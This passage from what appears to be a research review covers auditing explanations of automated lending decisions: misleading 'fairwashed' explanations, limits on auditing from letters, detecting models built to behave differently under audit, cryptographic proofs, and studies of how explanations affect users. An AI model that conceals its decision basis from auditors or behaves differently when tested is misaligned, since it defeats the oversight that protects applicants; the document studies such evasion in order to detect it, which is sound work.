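| 4 | Tool call that usually follows the retrieval | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that the first two steps get the same score on every run of this chain, so collecting more data or setting a higher threshold would not separate them. Replaying the original random choices separates them unless the tool call reversed the retrieval's result. If it did, the outcome is half of that result plus half of its opposite, which is always 0.5, so changing the retrieval appears to have no effect. Holding the later steps fixed still reveals the retrieval's direct effect.

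That exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, and it disappeared at every other weight Mahale tried. Partial cancellation seems more likely in practice. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also cause a later verification step to raise a flag. A score of zero can also mean the test measured nothing. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the call would produce the same result every time, so the call would appear to have no influence however much the outcome depended on it.

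Mahale's proposed list of records would require companies to record the random choices, but a replay also requires the company's computers to repeat the calculation exactly. Mahale cites an experiment in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and still produced 80 different answers, because the load on the servers affected the calculations.

Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the logs that companies keep identify the steps that caused a decision. The experiment needed a live regulated system, and none was available, so the paper includes the plan but no results. The chain proves that a standard measure can credit a step that had no effect, but it does not show how often this happens with the agents that lenders use.

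## Whether an auditor can detect a misleading explanation

An explanation can give the wrong reasons even when the lender is honest. Bordt and colleagues are more worried about lenders that expect refused applicants to use the explanation against them. Because many explanations fit the same decision, such a lender can often choose one that is hard to contest and contains nothing false.

Bordt and colleagues list four choices that let a lender influence its explanations: the explainer, its settings, the comparison data, and the decision model itself. The choice of model is the easiest to overlook. On a dataset of diabetes patients, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In a test on the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of decision trees also worked for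 a logistic regression. A lender could therefore choose a model partly for the explanations it produces, and an examiner would struggle to object if the model also predicted well.

People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, because a lie makes others trust them less later. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive may be missing when someone receives a single explanation and has no further contact with the company. Researchers have shown that companies can produce explanations that hide unfair treatment. An auditor's chance of noticing depends mostly on what the auditor can examine.

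### With only the decisions and explanations

A lender sends thousands of letters, so applicants could pool theirs and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how much an auditor could learn this way without access to the model. Like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, they treat an explanation as a simple rule that should also hold for similar people. The auditor finds other applicants whom the rule covers and counts how often the lender's decisions contradict it.

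This works only if the pool contains enough similar people. If a rule covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 letters will contain about ten others to check it against. If it covers one in a million, the pool will probably contain none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method avoids this problem. Let λ be the share of the population that the narrowest explanation covers, and ε the error the auditor will tolerate. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations that will give the auditor a wrong estimate at least a third of the time unless the number of cases *n* satisfies

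$$n>\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small ε, halving the share of people covered roughly doubles the number of cases needed. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is not far off.

Explanations tend to cover fewer people as the number of inputs grows. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, any straight-line explanation for certain people is either wrong about at least a sixth of those it covers or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That limit is one person in 81 with five inputs and less than one in a billion with 20, the number in the German credit data.

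Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. Their proof concerns the worst case, and they accept that auditors can check some explanations when the data is a table with few inputs. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP lists each input's share in a decision without stating a rule or whom the rule applies to. Other applicants' decisions can't contradict such a list, so SHAP is probably harder to audit from letters alone, as is the bare list of reasons in an American notice. Even an explanation that can be checked against other applicants' decisions, and passes, may mislead in some other way.

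### Comparing errors between groups

An auditor can learn more if the lender supplies a stand-in model that is supposed to explain all its decisions. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) considers a case where people who suspect discrimination give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor runs their data through the stand-in and compares its outputs with the real decisions. The auditor needs no access to the decision model, and the lender can't revise decisions it has already sent.

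Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The table compares two possible stand-ins that each match the lender's decision for 86% of people.

| | Honest, group A | Honest, group B | Misleading, group A | Misleading, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants shown as refused | 14% | 14% | 20% | 5% |
| Refused applicants shown as approved | 14% | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Approval rate shown | 57.2% | 42.8% | 50% | 50% |

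An auditor can't distinguish the honest stand-in from the misleading one by fidelity alone. The approval rates aren't conclusive either, because even the honest stand-in shrinks the gap from 20 points to 14.4. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect stand-in with equal error rates in both groups always understates the gap. But the misleading stand-in makes different mistakes about each group. Their detector measures the difference between the two groups' error rates and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

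They tested it with four kinds of decision model on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, incomes and bank marketing. The measured difference rose as the stand-ins concealed more. In one case, halving the gap a stand-in showed quadrupled the measured difference.

How well the detector works against a company that knows about it depends on the threshold. One model trained on the defendants' data had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, a stand-in showing no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 10.7 points, so a company could still hide half the unfairness. A lower threshold would catch more misleading stand-ins, but it might also fail an honest one whose errors are somewhat uneven.

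The method also requires the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, and it works only for yes-or-no decisions and two groups. It tests an explanation of the whole model, so it would not show whether any one applicant's letter was accurate.

### When the model behaves differently under test

An auditor who can run new cases through the decision model can test the reasons in a letter by altering the applicant's file. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are useless to such an auditor because the auditor can test the model itself for discrimination. Testing the model is a good way to investigate a lender's overall conduct, but applicants will still act on their letters, so someone has to check those too.

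*XAudit* (2022) finds that accurate explanations can also reduce the number of cases an auditor has to run, though the reduction varies greatly between methods. It leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so an auditor who distrusts the lender can't count on this reduction.

Direct tests are informative only if the model treats the auditor's cases as it treats real applicants. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a way to check this when the auditor uses LIME or SHAP, both of which run many altered files through the model. The auditor first collects realistic cases and the model's decisions on them. Each further decision then gets a score based on the most similar of those cases:

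$$s=\frac{d_{\text{different}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to similar cases that received the same decision, and $d_{\text{different}}$ is the distance to those that received the opposite one. A low score means the decision looks out of place. If low scores are much more common among the explainer's altered files than among real ones, the model may be treating the two differently.

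Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants and crime rates in American communities. For each explainer, they compared five models built to conceal what their decisions depended on with three that were not.

| Explainer | Difference for honest models | Difference for concealing models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

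The right threshold would have caught every concealing model without flagging an honest one. A wide range of thresholds would have worked for SHAP, but for LIME the threshold had to fall between 0.11 and 0.12. A real auditor would have to choose it before knowing which lenders were honest, and could easily get it wrong with LIME. LIME's altered files are less realistic than SHAP's, so even an honest model's decisions on them can look strange.

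The models in the experiment followed very simple rules, such as deciding by a single characteristic. A lender's real model would be harder to judge. Carmichael and Scheirer add that realistic data can be expensive to collect, and that an auditor should limit the rate of queries to avoid suspicion. They did not test companies that conceal only occasionally.

### What the auditor has to keep secret

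Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an auditor who tests whether a company favours one group over another. To notice false answers, the auditor needs some idea of what honest ones would look like. The researchers prove that a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always give answers that look both plausible and fair. At least one plausible set of answers must also be fair, since otherwise the auditor would know the company was unfair without testing it, and the company can give that set. An auditor therefore can't rely on a public dataset to spot false answers, because the company can see it too.

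The detector that Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues propose also has this weakness. Bourrée and colleagues point out that its expectations come from the company's own model, so the company knows exactly what they are.

They propose instead that the auditor collect a private dataset with known correct answers and flag a company whose answers disagree with it too often. In tests on American employment records and photographs of celebrities, a company could still hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, depending on the data and model. When they increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero for the task of judging whether someone in a photograph was smiling. In the other three experiments, including both on employment, a company could still hide some unfairness.

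Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models give nearly the same answers and a false one stands out. Loan default is much harder to predict, so lending is probably closer to the employment case. An auditor of lenders would also have trouble finding the correct answers, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

In lending, the decisions applicants have already received may be a better source of private knowledge. Bourrée and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect genuine answers from a company's real model, but every loan applicant receives one. An auditor could collect some of these decisions from applicants without telling the lender whose they were, then check whether the model under test reproduces them. This would cover only applications that people had submitted, but testing a stated reason usually requires altered ones.

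Detection also depends on the type of model the company uses. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) summarises earlier work showing that an auditor may be unable to detect manipulation when a company uses a highly flexible model, even if the auditor knows its type. Rudin argues for readable models mostly on other grounds, but this gives regulators another reason to prefer them.

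Bourrée and colleagues mention that researchers found inconsistencies in data Meta had given to scientists and, on another occasion, a difference in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study. Both findings show that an auditor can't assume that what a company supplies for a study matches its normal operations, though they don't show that Meta intended to mislead anyone. Regulators also usually have to announce an audit in advance, and a company can change its model once the audit is over.

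### With the model, data and code

An auditor who has a copy of the model can run it privately, so the lender can't adjust the model's answers. With the explainer's code, the auditor can also check that the lender implemented it properly and chose sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues accept that this rules out manipulation of the explainer, but warn that the auditor still has no unique correct explanation to compare with the lender's, and no obvious grounds for rejecting one accurate model in favour of another. Examining a system that a large team has built may also take more staff than a regulator has.

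Their first objection is weaker against explanations that make a definite claim, such as counterfactuals, because the auditor can check whether the claim is true by running the model once.

The auditor must also know that the copy is the same model the lender used to refuse the applicant. Lenders retrain their models, and a dishonest lender could hand over a different version. Cryptographic methods can verify that the models match, even if the lender never reveals the model.

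### Proving how an explanation was computed

A cryptographic commitment is a short code calculated from a model's weights. The lender publishes the code before it receives any applications. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the lender can't later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the lender prove that it ran a certain calculation on the committed weights without disclosing them.

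*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools to prove that a lender ran LIME correctly. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers determine which altered copies of the applicant's file LIME uses, so the lender can't choose convenient ones. The proof covers the model's output on every copy and the linear formula that LIME fits to those outputs. Finding the best formula inside a proof would be slow, so the lender fits the formula outside the proof and proves only that it is close enough to the best one.

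Yadav and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, two of them about credit, with 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tested a version that starts from the nearest case it can find with the opposite decision. A refused applicant may learn more from this version about what separates them from approval. The average computing resources needed for one explanation of a small neural network were as follows.

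| | Standard LIME | Starting from the nearest opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The tests ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. At these speeds, a lender would need about 20 hours to produce proofs for 1,000 refusals with standard LIME, and more than three days with the other version. An applicant could check a proof almost instantly. However, the neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, and the other models had five or six decision trees. A lender's model may be far larger, and proving its explanations could take far longer.

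### What such a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the lender followed the stated procedure on the committed model, but not that the resulting explanation is faithful. In the earlier loan example, LIME's formula gave an applicant with neither problem a negative default risk. A lender could prove that it had calculated that formula correctly, but the formula would still be wrong as a description of the whole model.

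Unless a regulator fixes LIME's settings, the lender can also choose settings that suit it before committing to them. If a loan officer refused the applicant after the model approved the loan, even a perfect proof about the model would not reveal the officer's reasons.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could train the committed model so that its explanations look harmless while its decisions are biased. They suggest preventing this with a proof of how the company trained the model. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at J.P. Morgan, have since developed such a proof for the tree-based method XGBoost. It shows, without revealing the model or the data, that the company produced the model by running the standard training procedure on a committed dataset. That would rule out a training procedure designed to produce harmless-looking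 explanations, but not a badly chosen dataset.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving how a model was trained as substantially harder than proving how it produced a single output, because training takes much longer and often involves randomness. It also describes a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints. Such a proof may be more useful to a regulator worried about discrimination than a proof about LIME, because it directly concerns the model's behavior. *Show Me You Comply…Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs more generally to audit confidential models for legal compliance. Bourrée and colleagues note that cryptographic methods demand more of companies than ordinary testing does, and that companies have not yet adopted them.

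*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that recent systems can also prove that a committed language model generated an entire text from a given input. If a language model wrote a refusal letter, such a proof would show which model wrote it and from what input, but not that the reasons in the letter were true.

Counterfactual explanations avoid much of this difficulty. To support the claim that lower balances would have led to approval, a lender could prove that the committed model refuses the applicant's file but approves the same file with lower balances. This would show that the claim itself is true, at least for the committed model. The proof should also take much less computation, because it covers two runs of the model instead of the hundreds that LIME needs.

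### Whether liability is enough

One objection is that regulators don't need any of this, because lenders that deceive applicants risk lawsuits, fines and exposure by their own staff. This is partly right about deliberate fraud. Building a misleading explainer would probably involve several people, any of whom could report it, and leave a trail of code and messages. A court can also order a lender to hand over material that applicants would never see.

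But how well a penalty deters depends on the chance of being caught. If a lender gains $1 million from misleading letters and expects a 2% chance of discovery, a penalty below $50 million won't deter it on financial grounds alone. An applicant with a plausible letter has little reason to sue, and Bordt and colleagues note that enforcement of the GDPR is generally weak. Technical tests make liability more effective by raising the chance of discovery.

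Whistleblowers are also less likely to come forward about the manipulation that most concerns Bordt and colleagues. A lender may break no rule by picking the most convenient of several accepted explainers or baselines, so its staff may see nothing to report. If an explainer is wrong by accident, it's possible that nobody at the lender knows. Liability could still encourage a lender to test its explainer, but only if the law penalises carelessness as well as deception. If the law penalises only deception, a lender may prefer not to check for errors.

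## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can pass an auditor's tests and still be of little use to its reader. An applicant who accepts a refusal needs to know what to change, while one who thinks the lender made a mistake needs evidence to get the decision reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common kinds of explanation can't supply that evidence, however accurate they are.

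### What counts as a mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender by its own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so it makes a mistake whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. But it can't see the future, so it estimates each applicant's risk and sets a cut-off. By that more modest standard, a refusal is a mistake if

$$\hat r(\tilde x)>c\quad\text{although}\quad r(x)\le c$$

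where *c* is the cut-off, $\hat r(\tilde x)$ is the model's estimate from the file the lender holds, and *r(x)* is the true risk for someone with the applicant's real details. The two can differ because the model estimates badly or because the file is wrong. If all the facts point towards default, but the applicant later wins the lottery and repays, the refusal was a mistake only by the first standard.

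### What a strange explanation proves

Many legal scholars and computer scientists have hoped that explanations would expose mistakes by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash when they used the German credit data with a decision tree they had allowed to grow too complex. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's explanation also indicated that asking for more improved this applicant's chances.

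Both explanations correctly described the tree, which refused the smaller loan and approved the larger one. That makes little sense, but it shows only that the tree was wrong about at least one of the loans. Perhaps it should have approved both, or refused both.

The proof uses a hypothetical lender that approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The lender's model doubles the true chance for weaker applicants. Someone with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while someone with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and receives a loan. The refused applicant can point to a very similar person who got a loan, but by the lender's own standard neither should have got one.

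A backwards trend in LIME is even weaker evidence that the lender's decisions are wrong. For stronger applicants, the same model's estimates fall as the true chance rises, so it estimates 90% for someone whose true chance is 55% and 80% for someone whose true chance is 60%. The lender correctly approves both even though the trend is wrong.

They make a similar argument about explanations that state a rule, such as "the model refuses long loans to people with weak current accounts". Suppose common sense says that anyone with good savings should be approved. If that is always true, the model must be wrong to refuse long loans to people who have good savings but weak current accounts. In their counterexample, however, the applicant falls just outside the common-sense rule. An applicant with good savings would have a strong case, but wouldn't need the explanation to make it, since the refusal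 alone would contradict the common-sense rule.

The argument covers only mistakes about risk. If a truthful explanation shows that a lender counted an applicant's race against them, the applicant has legal grounds to challenge the refusal even if the risk estimate was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds out of their analysis.

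### Evidence that justifies a reversal

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

| Evidence | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| The file contains wrong data, and the correct data would change the decision | The data the lender used, and a way to rerun the model |
| The model left out a fact that would change the decision | Someone at the lender who will consider it |
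| Equally good models disagree about the applicant | The results from those other models |

Explanations most clearly help people when a decision was based on wrong data. If the high card balances in the earlier loan example belong to a stranger, correcting them lowers the applicant's predicted risk from 40% to 15%, and the lender approves the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants show this by running the model on a limited number of alternative files. The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected file, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny that.

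Rerunning the model doesn't require an explainer, but the applicant first has to find the error. The letter helps with that only if it gives the real reason for the denial. If it cites a short credit history when a stranger's balances, listed in the applicant's file by mistake, caused the denial, the applicant will check the wrong entry.

The paper illustrates overlooked facts with a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Similarly, a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The paper proves that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision maker uses it as well as possible. But applicants will mostly submit facts that help them, so a lender would have to allow for what they leave out. The model also has no input for the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person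 that it matters.

### When equally good models disagree

Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way except for arbitrary settings, such as random numbers, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version, which is that

$$P(\text{wrong decision})\ge\min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

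where the probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from those the lender's training process could produce. They conclude that disagreement gives an applicant grounds to contest the decision, unless the lender has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others.

However, the 30% describes the training process before anyone knows which model the lender will use. It doesn't mean that a refused applicant has at least a 30% chance of having been refused wrongly. If refusal is the right decision, all 70 models that refuse are right, including the lender's, and the 30 that would approve are wrong. The same figures could apply to an approved applicant, and they would not prove that the lender should take the loan back.

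Disagreement among models therefore shouldn't oblige a lender to approve an applicant. If a lender had to approve whenever any model did, the outcome would depend on how many models it trained. If each model independently had a 5% chance of approving an applicant, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 models would approve. Following the majority avoids this problem but would still leave the applicant in the example without a loan.

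The reason the models disagree also matters. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%, and its models give two applicants an average risk of 21%. For one applicant, the estimates all lie between 18% and 24%. For the other, half the models estimate 2% and half estimate 40%. The first applicant is close to the cut-off, as some applicants always will be. The second applicant's risk is poorly known, so a loan officer who asked for more information might learn something decisive.

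A duty to review cases like the second would be easier to defend than a duty to approve them. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend only that lenders tell applicants how far the models disagree. They acknowledge that training several models that must each meet fairness standards could be a significant burden.

They also argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The argument is fairly strong for wrong data and overlooked facts, because the law lets people correct their data and state their case. It is weaker for disagreement between models, where it relies on a recital under which companies should use suitable statistical methods and minimise errors.

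### Following the advice in a letter

For applicants who accept the decision, a true statement about the model can still be bad advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that counterfactual and principal-reason explanations both name a few inputs and leave out the rest. To be useful, these explanations have to assume that a person can do something to change a named input without affecting the others.

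Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and two for each six months in the same job, with a pass mark of 60. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in the same job for two and a half years scores 55. The lender's rejection letter truthfully says that another $5,000 of income would have been enough.

| What the applicant does | Income points | Job points | Total | Decision |
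|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 10 | 55 | Refuse |
| Takes a new job at $52,000 | 52 | 0 | 52 | Refuse |
| Stays six months and gets a $3,000 raise | 48 | 12 | 60 | Approve |

Changing jobs raises the applicant's income by more than the letter required, but it lowers the score. The smaller raise is enough because the applicant also gains six months in the job. Length of employment wasn't in the letter, so the applicant had no reason to protect it. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career. That would help here, but the lender would have to know how the two are connected in the applicant's life.

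Another assumption is that the lender can compare different inputs by how much they vary in its data. On that basis, one lender might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another with $10,000. They could then recommend different changes to the same applicant, though neither figure measures which change would be easier to make. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance, for example, won't stay just because a lender values long employment.

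Barocas and colleagues also question the assumptions that the model is stable, that more of a favourable attribute always improves an applicant's chances, and that the only outcomes are yes and no. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who stays in a job to qualify could stay too long. A lender also sets an interest rate, and it might tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that paying off debt would lead to a cheaper one. The lender can choose which loan to explain according to its own interests.

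Better advice would require more information about the applicant, such as their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their autonomy. Lenders, unlike lawyers, generally have no duty to act in the interests of the people who tell them private things. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, lets applicants use what they know about their own lives, but it also reveals more of the model, which lenders want to protect.

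Giving advice can also conflict with giving reasons. A search for the easiest change favours inputs the applicant controls, so it may hide that the decision depended mostly on something they can't change. The applicant might then blame themselves for a refusal they should have contested. That would be a serious failure in US credit law, which exists partly to prevent discrimination.

### Asking the lender to defend its decision

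Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies formally comply with the law without giving consumers anything they can use. He compares a bank that relies on an outside credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge may follow the expert's opinion, but should not give "the expert decided" as the only reason for a judgment. A bank should likewise have to explain why the data it used was relevant and how the score led to its decision.

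A lender's justification would do little for an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts, because it would make sense if the debts were the applicant's. The evidence that technical explanations confuse people comes largely from studies of professionals. Górski cites his own earlier studies, in which lawyers struggled to make sense of text that software had highlighted as important, and found explanations of tax decisions unlike anything they normally worked with. Refused borrowers might react differently, especially if they were told plainly what would have had to be different for them to get the loan.

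Legal research offers companies limited guidance on which explainer to use. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area requires something different and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found in a 2026 systematic review that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

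### What experiments with the public measure

Researchers often test whether people understand or trust a system, which is easier than testing whether they can tell when it is wrong about them. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), 103 people recruited online took a quiz about a credit approval system. Some saw a standard explanation, while others could also click on words in it to learn more. The quiz measured how well each version answered people's questions about the system. A refused applicant could do well on the quiz and still not know whether the lender had the right data.

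Trust can even work against the person affected. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI reached its decision made people trust AI-assisted court rulings more and made them less likely to say they would appeal an unfavourable one. That is a good result if the ruling is correct, but if it is wrong, the explanation has discouraged someone from challenging it.

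A lender might therefore benefit from sending reassuring explanations whether or not they are true. A regulator that judged explanations by customer satisfaction would reward this practice. A better test would give people both correct and incorrect decisions and measure whether the explanations made them more likely to challenge the incorrect ones in particular.

### A trial with biased diagnoses

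Sarah Jabbour and colleagues used this kind of test in a randomised trial of 457 American hospital clinicians, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without help, then six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older.

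About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows.

| AI prediction | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy far more than the ordinary ones raised it. Heat maps recovered only about two points of that loss, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have reversed the whole loss.

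The clinicians were reading case descriptions, and with real patients they might have been more careful or had less time. The result is still a serious problem for rules that rely on a professional to catch the software's mistakes. The American exemption for decision support software, for example, is based on the assumption that clinicians won't depend too much on a recommendation if they can review the basis for it.

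### When explanations improve professional decisions

Other experiments suggest that most of the benefit of AI advice comes from the prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories with or without AI. The table gives the effect on accuracy in standard deviations.

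| Comparison | Effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | Yes |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | Yes |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 would move an average participant to about the 70th percentile, and an effect of 0.09 to only about the 54th. The largest gains from explanations came from the least reliable studies. Without those studies, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

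Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 compared with AI alone, while counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02. But the estimate for counterfactuals was imprecise, and the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. The studies also tested how well people classified cases, and helping with that isn't the main purpose of counterfactuals. The finding is a reason not to assume that counterfactuals help a loan officer review a score, but it is weak evidence about their value to the applicant.

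The average effect is small, but some individual effects are larger. In a medical imaging study that Haag describes, people performed better and with less mental effort when given explanations of why the AI had chosen a diagnosis than when given more detailed explanations. In an investment task, by contrast, explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information and sometimes made their decisions worse. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 studies of heat maps, found that they sometimes helped but often had no effect or did harm. Heat maps helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. A developer looking for faults in a model may therefore get more from a heat map than a doctor trying to diagnose a patient.

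Explanations can have a larger effect on whether professionals follow advice. In a 2025 experiment in npj Digital Medicine, Hur and colleagues gave 63 doctors recommendations from decision support software and measured how far the doctors moved towards them. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), doctors who saw only the recommendation averaged 0.50. Adding a SHAP chart raised the average to 0.61, and adding both the chart and an explanation in clinical language raised it to 0.73. Trust and satisfaction also rose.

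Doctors who are too sceptical of good software would make better decisions if they followed it more, but following a biased model like the one in Jabbour's trial more closely would make their decisions worse. Hospitals that introduce explanations therefore need to measure doctors' decisions separately for cases where the software is right and cases where it is wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that leads doctors to accept all of the software's advice could look like a success as long as the software is usually right.

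### Whether faithful explanations would have helped

More faithful explanations wouldn't have solved the problems that Freiesleben et al. and Barocas et al. describe. The tree did favor the larger loan, and another $5,000 of income would have been enough. The applicants lacked information about the world, such as their true risk or how a new job would affect their score, which no description of the model contains.

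The answer is less clear for the clinicians. In Jabbour's trial, some of the heat maps for biased predictions did contain a warning, because they highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. But a heat map can show only which parts of an image influenced a prediction, not that the model predicts pneumonia for anyone over 80. A doctor would find that rule much easier to reject if it were stated in words, but the trial didn't test whether such an explanation would have worked.

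Haag couldn't compare valid explanations with invalid ones, because most of the studies didn't report how valid their explanations were. A direct test would show two groups of professionals the same predictions, one group with faithful explanations and the other with plausible but false ones. If both groups made equally good decisions, faithfulness would help professionals less than its supporters expect.

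## What an audit should require when explanation and decision come from different systems

Suppose a bank's credit model scores an application, an explainer ranks the factors behind the score, and a language model writes the refusal letter. A fault in any of the three can put a false reason in the letter, so an auditor who reviews only the credit model will miss some faults. An audit could include up to eight requirements, which differ greatly in cost and in the faults they can detect.

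### Keeping a record and disclosing the method

The most basic requirement is a record that ties each letter to the exact version of the model that made the decision, the data it used and the score it produced. Better Markets (2026), answering questions from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, asks lenders to keep whatever is needed to reconstruct any individual decision. With this record, an auditor could catch a letter that cites data the model never received, and a lender couldn't give the auditor a newer model instead. The record doesn't show whether the reasons in the letter are true, but nobody can test them without it. Storage is cheap for an ordinary credit model, though lenders would be holding personal data for longer.

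European law won't guarantee such a record even after the AI Act's postponed logging duty takes effect. Mahale points out that the act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, not for credit scoring. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months. Someone who challenges a refusal a year later might find a full description of the system but no record of their own case.

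Regulators could also require lenders to disclose the explainer, its settings, the baseline, and the table or language model that turns factors into sentences. Bordt and colleagues say a lender can exploit most of these choices. Disclosure would let an examiner repeat the calculation, and requiring lenders to declare their method in advance would stop them from picking a convenient baseline for each applicant. The burden would be small except where disclosure exposes trade secrets, and lenders could show those to the examiner alone. Disclosure doesn't make the reasons right, though, because a lender can openly use a poor baseline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems* also favours transparency rules, and warns that unaudited automation won't fix unequal access to credit.

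### Rerunning the model on 300 refusals

The most direct test of a letter is to change the factor it cites and run the decision model again, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues' standard implies. If that factor is a short credit history, the auditor enters a longer one and checks how far the estimated risk falls.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 notices at random from all of a lender's refusals and tests the main reason in each. In 24 of them, the score barely moves. That is a failure rate of 8%, but another sample of 300 would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% interval is

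$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is 0.08, *n* is 300 and *z* is 1.96, which gives about 5.4% to 11.6%. If the lender refuses 20,000 people a year, somewhere between 1,100 and 2,300 of them receive a main reason that had little to do with the refusal.

A sample with no failures would not prove that every letter was right. If 1% of all letters were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. An auditor who wanted to rule out a rate of 0.1% would need about 3,000 letters. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance what rate of false reasons it will tolerate. This lender fails if the limit is 5%, because even the bottom of the interval is above that, but if the limit is 10%, the audit doesn't show whether the lender passes.

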